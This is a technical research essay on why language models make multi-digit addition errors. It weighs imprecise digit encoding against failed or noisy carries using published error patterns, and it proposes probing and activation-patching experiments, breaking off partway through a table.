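If the model encodes the digits in the lower columns imprecisely, any carry potential it computes from them will also be imprecise, even if it adds perfectly. The noisy carry would then be a symptom of imprecise encoding. Wen and colleagues do not test this possibility, but their published figures allow two rough checks.

Suppose the model reads every operand digit with an independent error of standard deviation $b$. With $n$ operands, each column to the right contributes $n$ such errors, divided by 10, 100 and so on. The variances add up to $nb^2(1/100 + 1/10{,}000 + \dots)$, so

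$$\sigma = b\sqrt{\frac{n}{99}}.$$

For three operands and $\sigma = 0.05$, this gives a digit error of $b \approx 0.29$. The same error would affect the column the model is currently writing much more, because nothing there is divided by 10. The raw sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 and would round to the wrong whole number 31% of the time. Qwen3-4B got only about 14% of its digits wrong from all causes. Blur can therefore explain the noise only if the model reads the current column more precisely than the next one. That is quite possible, since the current column's digits matter most at that step.

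The second check uses the number of operands, $n$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise should grow only with the square root of $n$. Wen and colleagues fitted the formula to sums of three, four and five ten-digit numbers and found that the noise grew much faster.

| Number of operands | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted noise | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Expected from independent digit errors | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
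| Expected if all digit errors point the same way | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| Digit error $b$ needed to match the fit | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.11 |

The fitted noise increases fivefold, roughly with the cube of the number of operands. Even if the digit errors all had the same sign, the noise would increase by only two thirds. So a fixed amount of noise per digit, however large, cannot explain the results.

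Digit encodings that become less precise as the model handles more digits could still explain the growth in $\sigma$. The error per digit would have to rise from about 0.3 with three operands to more than 1 with five, perhaps because attention has to fit more digits into the same vector. This explanation would belong to the imprecise-encoding account. The noisy-carry account doesn't explain the growth any better, since it takes $\sigma$ from the data and does not predict how it should grow. Wen and colleagues attribute the growth partly to attention being divided among more operands, which could just as well make the digits imprecise as the carry.

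The fitted values may also exaggerate the growth in $\sigma$. If the model's raw sum is off by one more often as operands are added, those errors will occur at every carry potential and raise the minimum error rate between the thresholds. The formula has no term for these errors, so the fit can match the higher minimum only by increasing $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.12$ the predicted risk halfway between two whole numbers is practically zero, while at 0.25 it is almost 5%.

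Separating the two explanations would require measuring how precisely the model encodes the next column's digits while it writes the current column. The next column accounts for about 99% of the variance in the calculation above. If its digits were encoded precisely at that moment in sums where the carry went wrong, imprecise encoding could not be the source of the noise.

### Errors that build up in attention

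A second theory, from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), also explains arithmetic errors as small inaccuracies that cross a threshold, but it does not single out the carry. It assumes that a real model's attention differs slightly from that of an ideal network that always answers correctly. At each step the model should attend to only a few digits, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their combined size passes a threshold.

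They assume that the combined error is a random vector that can point in about $q$ directions, one for each plausible wrong token. If its typical length grows in proportion to the length $x$ of the numbers, the probability of a completely correct answer is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rx^2}\right),$$

where $r$ measures the noise per token, $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function and $\Gamma$ the complete one. The expression is the probability that the vector stays shorter than the threshold. Accuracy remains close to 100% for short numbers and then falls quickly.

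Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. For ordinary two-number addition, it fitted Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Pro. They suspected that Pro used different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that told the models to split the numbers into digits, add them in pairs and then carry. With those instructions, the formula fitted all three models. The instructions also made Flash more accurate. Its fitted curves give about 50% accuracy on 20-digit numbers with the plain prompt and 79% with the instructions.

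In the multiplication test, the three models multiplied 7869 by numbers of increasing length, and the formula again fitted the results for each model. Raju and Netrapalli then asked Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit had a label for its place, such as $x^3$ for the thousands. For ten-digit numbers, the fitted curves put Flash's accuracy at 32% with the original prompt and 97% with the polynomial prompt, compared with 72% for Pro with the original prompt. They attribute the improvement to the labels making it easier to attend to the right digit. But the new prompt also told the model to write out the total for every column before carrying anything, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

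Raju and Netrapalli's theory suggests a source for the noise that Wen and colleagues describe, but attention to the wrong digits could equally make an operand imprecise. Their evidence also comes from a different setting, in which all three models could reason in writing before they answered. They scored only complete answers, so their results do not show which digits were wrong or whether carries were involved. They point out that writing a token forces the model to choose one discrete value, which removes small errors before they accumulate. A model that writes down a carry of 1 no longer has to work with an estimate of 0.98, but a model that answers directly cannot correct its estimate this way.

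The theory allows errors to add up in two ways. If they are independent, the typical total error grows with the square root of the length, and if they all push in the same direction, it grows in proportion to the length. Raju and Netrapalli found that both versions fitted equally well on average, and chose the second because it gave more plausible values of $q$. But $q$ was still 0.56 for Pro's step-by-step addition, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. Neither version predicts a fivefold increase in noise from three operands to five, since the text to be read becomes only about two thirds longer.

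## What patterns of wrong digits can and cannot show

The three accounts predict different wrong answers, so researchers can partly test them by sorting a model's errors, without access to its internal vectors. This is often the only test available for commercial models, which outsiders cannot inspect. The table lists the errors that each account's definition implies for sums of two numbers.

| | Imprecise encoding | Carry propagation | Noisy carry |
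|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with no carries | As many errors as in other sums | Errors only to the left of a raw sum of 9, where the model may add a carry that isn't due | Errors almost only to the left of a column that adds up to 9 |
| Digits to the left of a column that totals 9 or 10 | Somewhat more errors than elsewhere | Nearly all the errors, but only where the raw sum is 9 | Nearly all the errors, most of them where the raw sum is 9 |
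| Size of the error in a digit | One if the model confuses neighbouring digits, otherwise any size | One | One |
| Accuracy as numbers get longer | Falls by a constant factor per column, or faster if longer numbers blur the digits more | Falls by a constant factor per column, or faster if the lookahead shrinks | Falls by a constant factor per column, or faster if the noise grows |
| Copying a number | Errors | No errors | No errors |

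### Why an off-by-one digit is not enough

Most of Qwen3-4B's errors were off by one, and Wen and colleagues interpreted these as carry errors by assuming that the model had added the digits in each column correctly. They support this assumption with probes. The wrong digits alone are not enough evidence for it, since misreading an operand digit can produce the same error as a wrong carry.

The total of the column to the right provides a better test. Suppose a model misreads digits so that each column's raw sum is one too high 1% of the time and one too low 1% of the time. If the column to the right totals 5, the answer digit is wrong 2% of the time. If that column totals 9, misreading it as 10 also creates a false carry, which raises the error rate to 3%. The rate is also 3% if it totals 10, because misreading it as 9 loses a carry. Misreading by one can thus raise the error rate beside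 a 9 or a 10 by about half. Failed carries would leave the digit beside a 5 correct and put nearly all the errors beside a 9 or a 10. If errors there are ten times as common as elsewhere, misreading can't be the main cause, unless the model misreads exactly those columns more often.

This test should use only the first wrong digit, because that digit becomes part of the model's input for every later digit. The models that Baeumel and colleagues tested rarely made errors unless the tens digits added up to 9. Even so, their frequent answer of 391 to 246 + 155 might look like the result of misreading a tens digit, because 391 is the correct answer to 236 + 155.

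### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues sorted errors in this way for commercial and open models current in 2025. Each model added 10,000 pairs of random numbers of equal length. Bie and colleagues graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a response if any number in it was correct.

They first set aside runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one. They then looked for *misalignment errors*, in which the first six digits match the sum of the operands with one of them shifted by up to ten columns. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first operand one column to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. There are 20 possible shifts and about a million six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

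For the remaining answers, they compared digits from the left and stopped at the first wrong one. They counted it as a close-carry error if it was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or one too low and that column totalled 10. Answering 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19 qualifies, because the tens digit is one too low and the units total 10. In 199 + 199 = 398, the middle column totals 19 including the carry, so a wrong hundreds digit would not qualify even though the correct answer contains a 9.

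| Model | Errors that fit either type | Usual shift in misaligned answers | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 column | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 columns | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 columns | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varies, in both directions | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 column | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 column | 1 |

Close-carry errors dominate in Claude Opus 4.1, while misalignment errors dominate in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, only 543 answers fitted both rules, while 9,347 fitted only the close-carry rule and 8,081 fitted only the misalignment rule. Close-carry answers usually differed from the correct sum in a few digits, while misaligned ones differed in many.

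Even if a model's only mistake were to misread columns by one, equally often in either direction, about 18% of its errors would fit the close-carry rule. In roughly half of these, the misread column totals 9 or 10 and the misreading changes its carry. In the other half, the column to the right happens to have the matching total. Claude Opus 4.1's share was far higher than 18%. Bie and colleagues also counted every combination of digit error and neighbouring total, and the two close-carry combinations were much more common than any other. The models' errors therefore depend on the column to the right, which is evidence against misread digits as the main cause of this type of error.

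The rules leave 37% of GPT-5's errors and 44% of Gemma's unexplained, apart from any runaway answers among them. Some of these could also be misalignment errors. The six-digit rule uses only the beginning of an answer, so it would miss errors where the model lined up the operands correctly at first but skipped a column halfway through. Skipping a column there would make the middle digits wrong but leave the first ones correct.

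### Do close carries fail independently?

If each close carry fails independently with probability $p$, as Bie and colleagues propose, the chance that a language model gets $i$ of them right and then fails is

$$p(1-p)^i,$$

and a sum with $n$ close carries comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 5\%$ and 15 close carries, for example, 46% of answers would be correct.

To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and kept those that the model answered correctly or got wrong through a close carry. They chose $p$ to match each model's overall error rate on these sums and checked where the first error fell. The formula often matched the results well, especially for Gemma 3 27B. However, several models failed less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which they connect with a general rise in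 accuracy in the lowest digits. Carry chains could explain part of the difference. In about one in five of these sums, the last close carry is in the units column, where no carry can arrive from the right, so a one-column lookahead is enough.

Independent errors across columns do not favour any of the three accounts. Misread digits, missed carries and noisy estimates would all produce them, as long as a failure in one column doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

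### Fetching the wrong column

A misaligned answer requires a different explanation from lost digits or lost carries. To begin its answer to 555555 + 123456 with 567900, a model would have to read most of the digits correctly. It would also have to pass a carry through a column with a raw sum of 9, because the shifted operands give 4 + 5 in the hundreds and 5 + 5 in the tens. The model adds correctly but fails to fetch the operand digits that belong to the column it is writing, so it pairs each digit with one from the wrong column. This does not mean that the models always read digits well, since the six-digit rule selects the answers in which they did.

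Fetching is difficult because a digit's place value depends on how many digits follow it. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the token 234 stands for 2,340 in 2348 but for 234,000 in 234856. The model has to determine the token's value from the rest of the number.

The errors of models with three-digit tokens show this dependence. GPT-5 was more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three, so that every token was full. Bie and colleagues found a strong three-digit cycle in the misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but none in those of the models with single-digit tokens. GPT-4o and Claude also tended to shift an operand by three columns, which is one full token. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so shorter tokens are not a remedy.

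Engineered networks show that fetching digits and carrying can be separate steps. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition circuits directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. One layer measures the length of the operands, and the next uses this length to fetch the two digits for the current column. The circuits from all ten sessions were exact on 3,000 sums of up to 30 digits, while the unmodified model became less accurate as the numbers grew. But according to the session reports, the circuits can still fail when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns add up to 9 before any carry. With random digits, fewer than one run of five such columns is expected in 3,000 sums of this size, so this kind of test would probably miss the weakness.

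Conversely, helping a model align digits does not teach it to carry. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) makes this point about the Abacus scaffold, which marks each digit's position in its number but does none of the carrying. The same paper reports training GPT-2 small, an older open model, on operands of up to six digits. A column-based format raised its accuracy on those lengths from 30% to 99.5%, but accuracy fell to 58% on operands one or two digits longer and to 1.4% on those three or four digits longer.

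### Earlier errors in GPT-3.5

In early 2024, Singh and Strouse found another alignment problem in GPT-3.5. They showed the March 2023 version eight solved examples, then asked it to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each. Its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when commas grouped the digits from the right. Other separators worked about as well, so the improvement came from the grouping and not from the commas themselves.

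Nearly all the damage from left grouping occurred when the answer was longer than both operands. In such sums only 8.25% of answers were correct. Apart from the few answers with no valid number or the wrong length, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. Their example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows what is special about that digit. The tokens are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
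|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second operand | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Answer | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The answer's second token begins with a 3, the sum of a carry and the last digits of the operands' *first* tokens, 0 and 2. Its next two digits, 1 and 5, come from the operands' second tokens, so the model has to combine digits from two pairs of tokens to write one token of the answer. The wrong fourth digits were off by many different amounts, which a single missed carry cannot explain. A failure to fetch the right digits could produce such errors, although Singh and Strouse left the mechanism open.

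Off-by-one errors remained when alignment was not a problem. Singh and Strouse found 77 of them among 1,300 sums grouped from the right and 900 grouped from the left with answers no longer than the longer operand. In 75 of the 77, the wrong digit was the last one in its token. That digit receives the carry from the next token, so the pattern fits the carry accounts. Misread operand digits would also have produced errors in the token's other two positions. Singh and Strouse did not report whether the next three digits were close to producing a carry, which would have been a more specific test.

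They found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This does not contradict the carry accounts, because a sum with five columns like 8 + 7 should be easier than one with a single carry that has to pass through a column whose digits add up to 9.

In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 rewrote each problem with commas before answering, and its accuracy rose almost to the level it reached when the commas were there from the start. The model must have copied nearly all the operands correctly, which is evidence against digits being lost in the embeddings. But it can copy a number one token at a time, while addition requires digits from two operands at once, so accurate copying doesn't rule out digits being lost between the embeddings and the addition.

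### Separating the close carries

Bie and colleagues classify close carries by the column's total, so their counts combine columns that the accounts treat differently. A total of 10 can come from a raw sum of 10 with no incoming carry or a raw sum of 9 with one, and only the second case depends on a carry chain. A total of 9 can also come from a raw sum of 9 with no incoming carry or a raw sum of 8 with one.

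The table below gives the share of interior columns in each group and the predicted error rate for the digit to the left. The one-column rule guesses at random when the raw sum is 9. The noise formula uses $\sigma = 0.05$. Both sets of predictions are for long sums.

| Total | Raw sum | Incoming carry | Share of columns | One-column rule | Noise formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 28% |
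| 9 | 8 | 1 | 4.5% | 0% | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.5% | 0% | 12% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 28% |

The four shares add to 19%, consistent with Bie and colleagues' estimate that about a fifth of columns are close carries. The noise formula predicts more errors beside a raw sum of 9 because the carry potential there tends to be nearer a whole number. If the model instead misreads the neighbouring column by one, the error rate should be about the same in all four groups.

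Raw sums of 9 should therefore account for all close-carry errors under the one-column rule, about 73% under the noise formula, and about 53% if the errors come from misreading. Anyone with the operands and the models' answers could calculate this share without a new experiment. A result near 53% would make imprecise encoding a plausible explanation again for errors that now look like failed carries.

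The split would distinguish the two carry accounts less well in accurate models. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise formula puts 94% of close-carry errors in columns with raw sums of 9, which would be hard to tell from 100%. Comparing error rates among those columns would help, because a model that uses only the next column to the right should err equally often whatever the remaining digits are, while a noisy estimate should fail most often when they are close to 00… or 99….

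Baeumel and colleagues separated raw sums of 9 from other columns, but only for three-digit sums and smaller models. Two of their sets could contain raw sums of 8 with an incoming carry or raw sums of 10 without one. On these sets, the three models with single-digit tokens got 6 of 600 hundreds digits wrong. If the tens digits were random, the noise formula with $\sigma = 0.05$ would predict about 14 errors. The lower count slightly favors a real carry-chain problem, but the noise level comes from a different model and the sets were not designed for this comparison.

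### What a sudden drop in accuracy means

If every column has the same chance of going wrong, accuracy on whole answers falls exponentially with length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models for addition, usually with 100 sums at each length and with tools disabled. Accuracy stayed high for longer than an exponential curve allows and then fell more steeply. They described it with

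$$\text{accuracy} = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of digits, $\beta_0$ is the error rate for a very short problem and $\alpha$ measures how quickly that rate grows. An exponential curve has $\alpha = 1$, and the data ruled this out for all four models. Several other steep curves fitted about as well, so the exact formula has no special status.

The same steep drop occurred in a task without carries, where the models replaced each letter of a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. The table gives the string length at which accuracy fell to 50%.

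| Model | Letters replaced | Digits added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |

Three of the four models failed on much shorter strings of letters than of digits, and Grok 4 failed on somewhat shorter ones. A steep drop in addition accuracy is therefore not evidence of a carry problem. The letter task also doesn't show that the models would miscopy digits, because it involves a substitution as well as copying, and tokens often contain several letters.

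Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions are not independent, as in Raju and Netrapalli's theory, where errors build up in the same direction. This conclusion and the close-carry results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Bie and colleagues compared positions within sums of similar length, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths. If the chance of an error per digit rises with the length of the numbers, accuracy will fall faster than exponentially even when the errors within each sum are independent.

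Newer models make too few errors on a small test for this kind of analysis. *Sketchpad* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The model got three wrong, all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and it finished each of those answers well within its token budget. To learn whether misalignment and close carries are still the main causes of errors, researchers would need to run many more sums at those lengths and record the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer.

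## Whether the correct digits are still readable when the answer is wrong

A lost digit and a lost carry can produce the same wrong answer, but they should look different inside the model. Researchers can train probes to read the operand digits, raw sums and carries from its internal vectors, then compare the probes' accuracy on sums the model got wrong with their accuracy on similar sums it got right. The three accounts predict different results for the wrong answers:

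| What the probe reads | Imprecise encoding | Carry propagation | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand digits | Less accurate | No difference | No difference |
| Raw sums | Less accurate | No difference | No difference |
| Carry into the column of the wrong digit | Less accurate if the lost digit is further right | Less accurate | Less accurate, with estimates just across a whole number from the true value |

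Published work covers parts of this test, mostly on short sums.

### How to run the comparison

1. The model adds many pairs of numbers, for example with ten digits each. The researchers record only the first wrong digit of each answer.
2. For each failure, they find a matching sum that the model gets right. They can construct candidates by changing the operand digits while keeping the raw sum of every column the same.
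3. They save the model's vectors at every layer and at three kinds of position: the operand digits' own tokens, the last token of each operand, and the token just before the wrong digit, where the model chooses that digit.
4. They train the probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. No operand in the test data may appear in the training data, and matching sums stay on the same side of the split.
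5. They compare the probes' accuracy on right and wrong answers, column by column and layer by layer.

As an example of matching, suppose a model answers 246 + 155 with 391 instead of 401. The raw sums are 3, 9 and 11. The problem 237 + 164 has the same raw sums, so it has the same carries and the same answer. There are 160 problems adding two three-digit numbers with these raw sums, so a correctly answered match should be easy to find unless the model gets nearly all of them wrong.

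Without matching, the carry would seem less readable in wrong answers, whatever caused the errors. Wrong answers are most common where a column narrowly makes or misses a carry, and the carry is harder for any probe to read there. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) groups problems more loosely, sorting sums of two 32-digit numbers by their longest run of columns with a raw sum of 9. That run can be anywhere in the number, but a decoding test would need it to be directly to the right of the wrong digit.

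Holding out whole operands prevents a probe from memorizing individual numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* trained its probes on 9,000 pairs of numbers between 0 and 999 and tested them on 3,000 other pairs. Each number appeared about nine times as the first operand in training, so almost every test operand had also appeared in training.

Position matters because a model may lose an operand digit while moving it to the answer position, and only the vector there would show that loss. The best layers to probe are those before the model has computed its output digit, because in later layers a probe can infer its target from that digit. Some models may have no such layer. In Qwen3-4B, the raw sum and the output digit became readable at the same layer.

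If misread digits caused all the errors, probe accuracy should drop sharply on the operand digits that determine a wrong answer digit. In a two-number sum, there are usually four of these, two in the same column as the answer digit and two in the next column to the right. The model would have to misread at least one of the four, so a probe that reads what the model reads would get at most 75% of them right. Averaged over all 20 digits of two ten-digit operands, one misread digit would lower accuracy only to 95%, a drop that researchers who report a single average could easily miss.

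A probe trained only on right answers might fail on wrong ones just because their vectors are different. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by training a probe only on wrong answers, in a task without arithmetic. The probe identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### The order in which Llama's sums become readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced the steps of an addition through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan saved the vector at the last token of the prompt after every layer and trained linear probes to read different quantities from it. Yan also used the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's vector directly into a prediction of the next token.

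| Layers | What becomes readable |
|---|---|
| By about 10 to 14 | Form of the sum (larger number first, smaller number first, or a number plus itself) |
| About 14 to 19 | Carries from the units, tens and hundreds |
| About 16 to 19 | The total, when it lies in a known range of ten numbers |
| After about 25 to 28 | Each digit of the answer |
| 23 to 32, most often 29 | The correct answer as the most likely next token |

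Yan describes the middle stage as handling column sums and carries, but the published results include no probe for each column's raw sum. The sum probes had to distinguish ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. That digit is also the last digit of the units column's raw sum.

The probe for the units digit of the answer was reading the same quantity but reached its highest accuracy several layers later. Yan had 4,000 sums for each range of totals but only 1,000 sums, spread over a much wider range, for the digit probes. This difference in data, rather than the order in which the model computes, may explain some of the delay between "sums" and "digits". Yan also does not report carry chains separately, so the carry probes may have relied mostly on the raw sum of a single column.

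Yan points out that the model does not necessarily use every quantity that can be read from it. The results also come almost entirely from correct answers, since Llama got 99.8% of three-digit sums right. Its accuracy fell to 84.6% on six-digit sums, which would have provided plenty of wrong answers, but Yan did not train carry or digit probes on those sums.

### Reading the correct digit behind a wrong answer

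Sun, Stolfo and Sachan examined wrong answers in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They had Gemma 2 2B solve 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, and it got 3,329 (about 1%) wrong. All but one of these wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, 66% had a wrong tens digit and 16% had a wrong units digit.

From these they chose 800 sums, about half of them wrong, and used 560 to train probes and 240 to test them. The probes read the vector at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In the last few layers, the probes identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Probes trained to read the *correct* hundreds digit did almost as well, at over 90%. The best of the probes that predicted whether the model's digit was right reached about 95%.

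About half of the sums had wrong answers, so a probe with 90% accuracy must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of those cases. It could not have done this if the model had completely lost the operand digits that determine the answer. However, an operand digit could still be blurred. If the model's encoding doesn't clearly distinguish a 3 from a 4, the model's vector may represent one answer most strongly and the other almost as strongly, and a probe could learn to pick the second.

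The choice of sums makes it easier for a probe to find the correct digits. Failures were far more common among the 800 sums than they would be in ordinary use, and the successes were mostly easy sums. A probe could therefore do well by picking the model's second choice whenever the model seemed unsure. In ordinary use, many of the uncertain answers would be right, and this method would make them wrong. Error detection has the same problem. If only 1% of answers were wrong, a detector with 95% accuracy on both right and wrong answers would give about five false alarms in every six warnings.

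Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model could use such a warning. They applied a detector to the written steps of school maths problems and asked the model to redo each flagged step. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones unchanged. Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on long sums, where it corrected only 0.08% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits. A second attempt starts from the same operands, so an imprecisely encoded digit or a difficult carry is likely to cause an error again.

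To check whether their probes were simply adding the operands themselves, Sun and colleagues trained further probes to read the operand digits at layer 5:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Second operand | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

These figures match a test set of 240 sums, in which the probe would have misread the first operand's tens digit 28 times. Sun and colleagues did not report how many of those 28 sums the model got wrong. If it got most of them wrong, that would support the imprecise-encoding account, while an even split between right and wrong answers would count against it. Even a clear result would need checking on more data, because 560 sums may be too few to train a reliable probe.

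The experiment also doesn't cover the middle digits, because Sun and colleagues' probes for the answer read only its first digit, even in a further test with operands of up to five digits.

### Probes that do the adding

Probes could read the operand digits at layer 5, but could read the correct answer only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues argue that if a probe could add the operands itself, it should have found the answer at layer 5 too. They conclude that the later probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. They do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer.

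This check does not fully settle the matter, because a probe may be unable to add digits in the form they have at layer 5 but able to add them in the form they have later. Even a linear probe can do some addition. Suppose a vector stores two operand digits, $a$ and $b$, along separate straight lines. A linear probe can give each possible raw sum $r$ the score

$$r(a+b) - \frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is highest when $r = a + b$. The probe then reads the raw sum correctly although the model has never added the digits. A linear probe can obtain the carry potential in the same way, since that is just a weighted sum of the operand digits.

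The same objection applies to the hundreds digit in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Because all the totals were below 1,000, the digit never wrapped round from 9 to 0, and a linear probe could in principle calculate it from the size of the two operands. However, a simpler probe that placed the ten digits along one line failed in every layer, so the vectors probably did not store the operands in a form that would allow this calculation.

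A linear probe cannot calculate the *last digit* of a raw sum in this way. The pairs 1 + 1 and 6 + 6 both give a last digit of 2, while 1 + 6 and 6 + 1 both give 7. If the vector stores the two digits separately, the probe's score for 2 minus its score for 7 is one amount that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. The first two pairs and the last two each use 1 and 6 once as the first digit and once as the second, so their score differences must add up to the same total. To get all four pairs right, the probe would need a positive total for the first two and a negative total for the last two, so it must get at least one pair wrong.

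If a linear probe accurately predicts the last digit of a column's raw sum, that is good evidence that the model has added the column. Wen and colleagues used such a probe on Qwen3-4B. The success of a probe with a hidden layer is weaker evidence, because that probe can calculate the last digit itself.

If the vector contains the operand digits from the lower columns, a carry probe may succeed even on sums where the model never worked out the carry. The probe could then be as accurate on wrong answers as on right ones, even though a failed carry caused the errors. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the probe predicts the carry better than a second probe given only the operand digits decoded from the vector.

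### What is missing at the answer position

The vector at the answer position may contain very little about lower columns even when the model is working normally. Baeumel and colleagues could hardly read the units digit of the answer while Mistral and Gemma 2 were writing the hundreds digit, but this does not show that the models had lost the operands' units digits.

The same explanation may account for the difference Yan found between models. The sum probes, which had to distinguish totals by their units digit, worked well in Llama but much less well in Mistral-7B. Llama writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it needs the units digit before it writes anything, while Mistral needs only the hundreds digit at that point.

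Researchers therefore have to check whether a model has kept the lower operand digits by reading them at the operands' own positions or by waiting until the model writes the lower digits of the answer. The second method is harder to use after an error because the wrong digit changes the steps that follow. Researchers can replace that digit with the correct one and let the model continue, but this only shows how the model handles the lower columns once the higher one has been corrected.

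### How accurate a probe has to be

*States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) found that a probe's accuracy on whole numbers equalled the product of its accuracies on the individual digits, as it would if errors in different digits were independent. At 99% per digit, it would read a ten-digit number completely correctly only

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

of the time, and all three operands of a sum of ten-digit numbers only 74% of the time.

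If the model misread digits at that rate, 26% of such sums would contain a misread digit. Qwen3-4B got 72% of them wrong, so even at 99% accuracy, misread digits could be responsible for more than a third of its failures. The standard is stricter for a more accurate model. If a model gets 95% of sums of two ten-digit numbers right, misreading only one digit in 400 would explain all its errors. A probe with 99% accuracy misreads digits four times as often.

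Comparing right answers with matched wrong ones reduces this problem, because the probe's own errors should be about equally common in both groups.

### Failed sums with long operands

No published study appears to have decoded individual operand digits separately on long sums that a model got wrong and on matching sums that it got right. The closest studies each lack at least one part of the test:

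| Study | Problems | What the probes read | Right and wrong answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Two numbers of up to three digits | Carries, totals and answer digits | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Two three-digit numbers | Every operand digit, at one layer | Not for the operand digits |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* | Two numbers up to 999 | Last one or two digits of operands and sums | No |
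| Wen and colleagues | Three ten-digit numbers | Raw sum and carry | Only partly, since the accuracy is for both groups together |

Kadlčík and colleagues connected misread operands with wrong answers, but they read the embeddings of short, single-token numbers. Their result cannot show whether a model loses digits later, when it has to gather them from ten or more tokens.

Two of the other results suggest that a model can keep the operands but fail to combine them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, ordinary training on arithmetic was enough to make the last digits of the operands readable at the position where the model begins its answer. The last digit of the sum became much more readable after additional training on numerical tasks. The probes were linear, so they could not easily have calculated that digit themselves. But no carry enters the units column, so the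 difficulty there must have been in adding the digits.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that when two large models failed to add two numbers they had recalled, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, both numbers were still readable but their sum was almost absent. Numbers this short are easy to encode precisely, so the result may not apply to long operands.

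Wen and colleagues' experiment would be the most natural place to run the full test. Their data include 705 errors by Qwen3-4B at the fifth digit alone. Researchers would need to construct matching sums that the model answers correctly, then train probes for the three operand digits in that column and the three in the next.

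## What changes to internal activations show

Probes can show whether the operand digits and the carry are still readable when a model writes a wrong digit, but not which one caused the error. To find the cause, researchers can use activation patching. They replace the vectors that hold either the operand digits or the carry with vectors from sums the model gets right, and check which replacement corrects the digit.

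### Four repairs of the same wrong digit

The test starts from sums in which one answer digit changes for different reasons:

| Sum | Answer | Origin of the fourth digit |
|---|---|---|
| 3142346215 + 2415653582 | 5557999797 | 2 + 5 = 7, and no carry arrives |
| 3142346515 + 2415653582 | 5558000097 | 2 + 5 = 7, and a carry arrives |
| 3143346215 + 2415653582 | 5558999797 | 3 + 5 = 8, and no carry arrives |

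In the second sum, the hundreds digits add up to 10 and the carry passes through three columns with raw sums of 9. All three answers begin with 555, so a model with single-digit tokens has written the same digits in each case before it predicts the fourth. If the model gets all three sums right, patching activations between the first and second shows which vectors hold the carry, and patching between the first and third shows which hold the column's own operand digits.

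Now suppose that a model gets the second sum wrong and writes 5557. Running it again provides no correct vectors to copy, because the model makes the same mistake each time. The researchers need a donor, a similar sum that the model gets right. It could share the last seven digits of both operands with the failed sum and differ in the first three. They can copy the operand digits, the carry, both or neither from the donor. The definitions of the three accounts imply these results:

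| Operand digits | Carry | Imprecise encoding | Carry propagation | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
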